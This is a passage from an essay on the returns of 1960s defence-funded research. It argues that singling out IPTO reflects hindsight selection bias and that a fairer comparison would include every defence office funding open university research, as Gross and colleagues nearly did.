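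IPTO's return may therefore have been far above the average for defence, and an average dominated by missiles and aircraft would not show it. But anyone who singles out IPTO for this reason already knows that its projects succeeded, the kind of selection Mingardi complains about. A fairer comparison would include every defence office that paid for open university research in the 1960s, whether or not anybody remembers its projects. Gross and his colleagues come closest, because they identified scientists by who was paying them in 1970 rather than by what became of their work.
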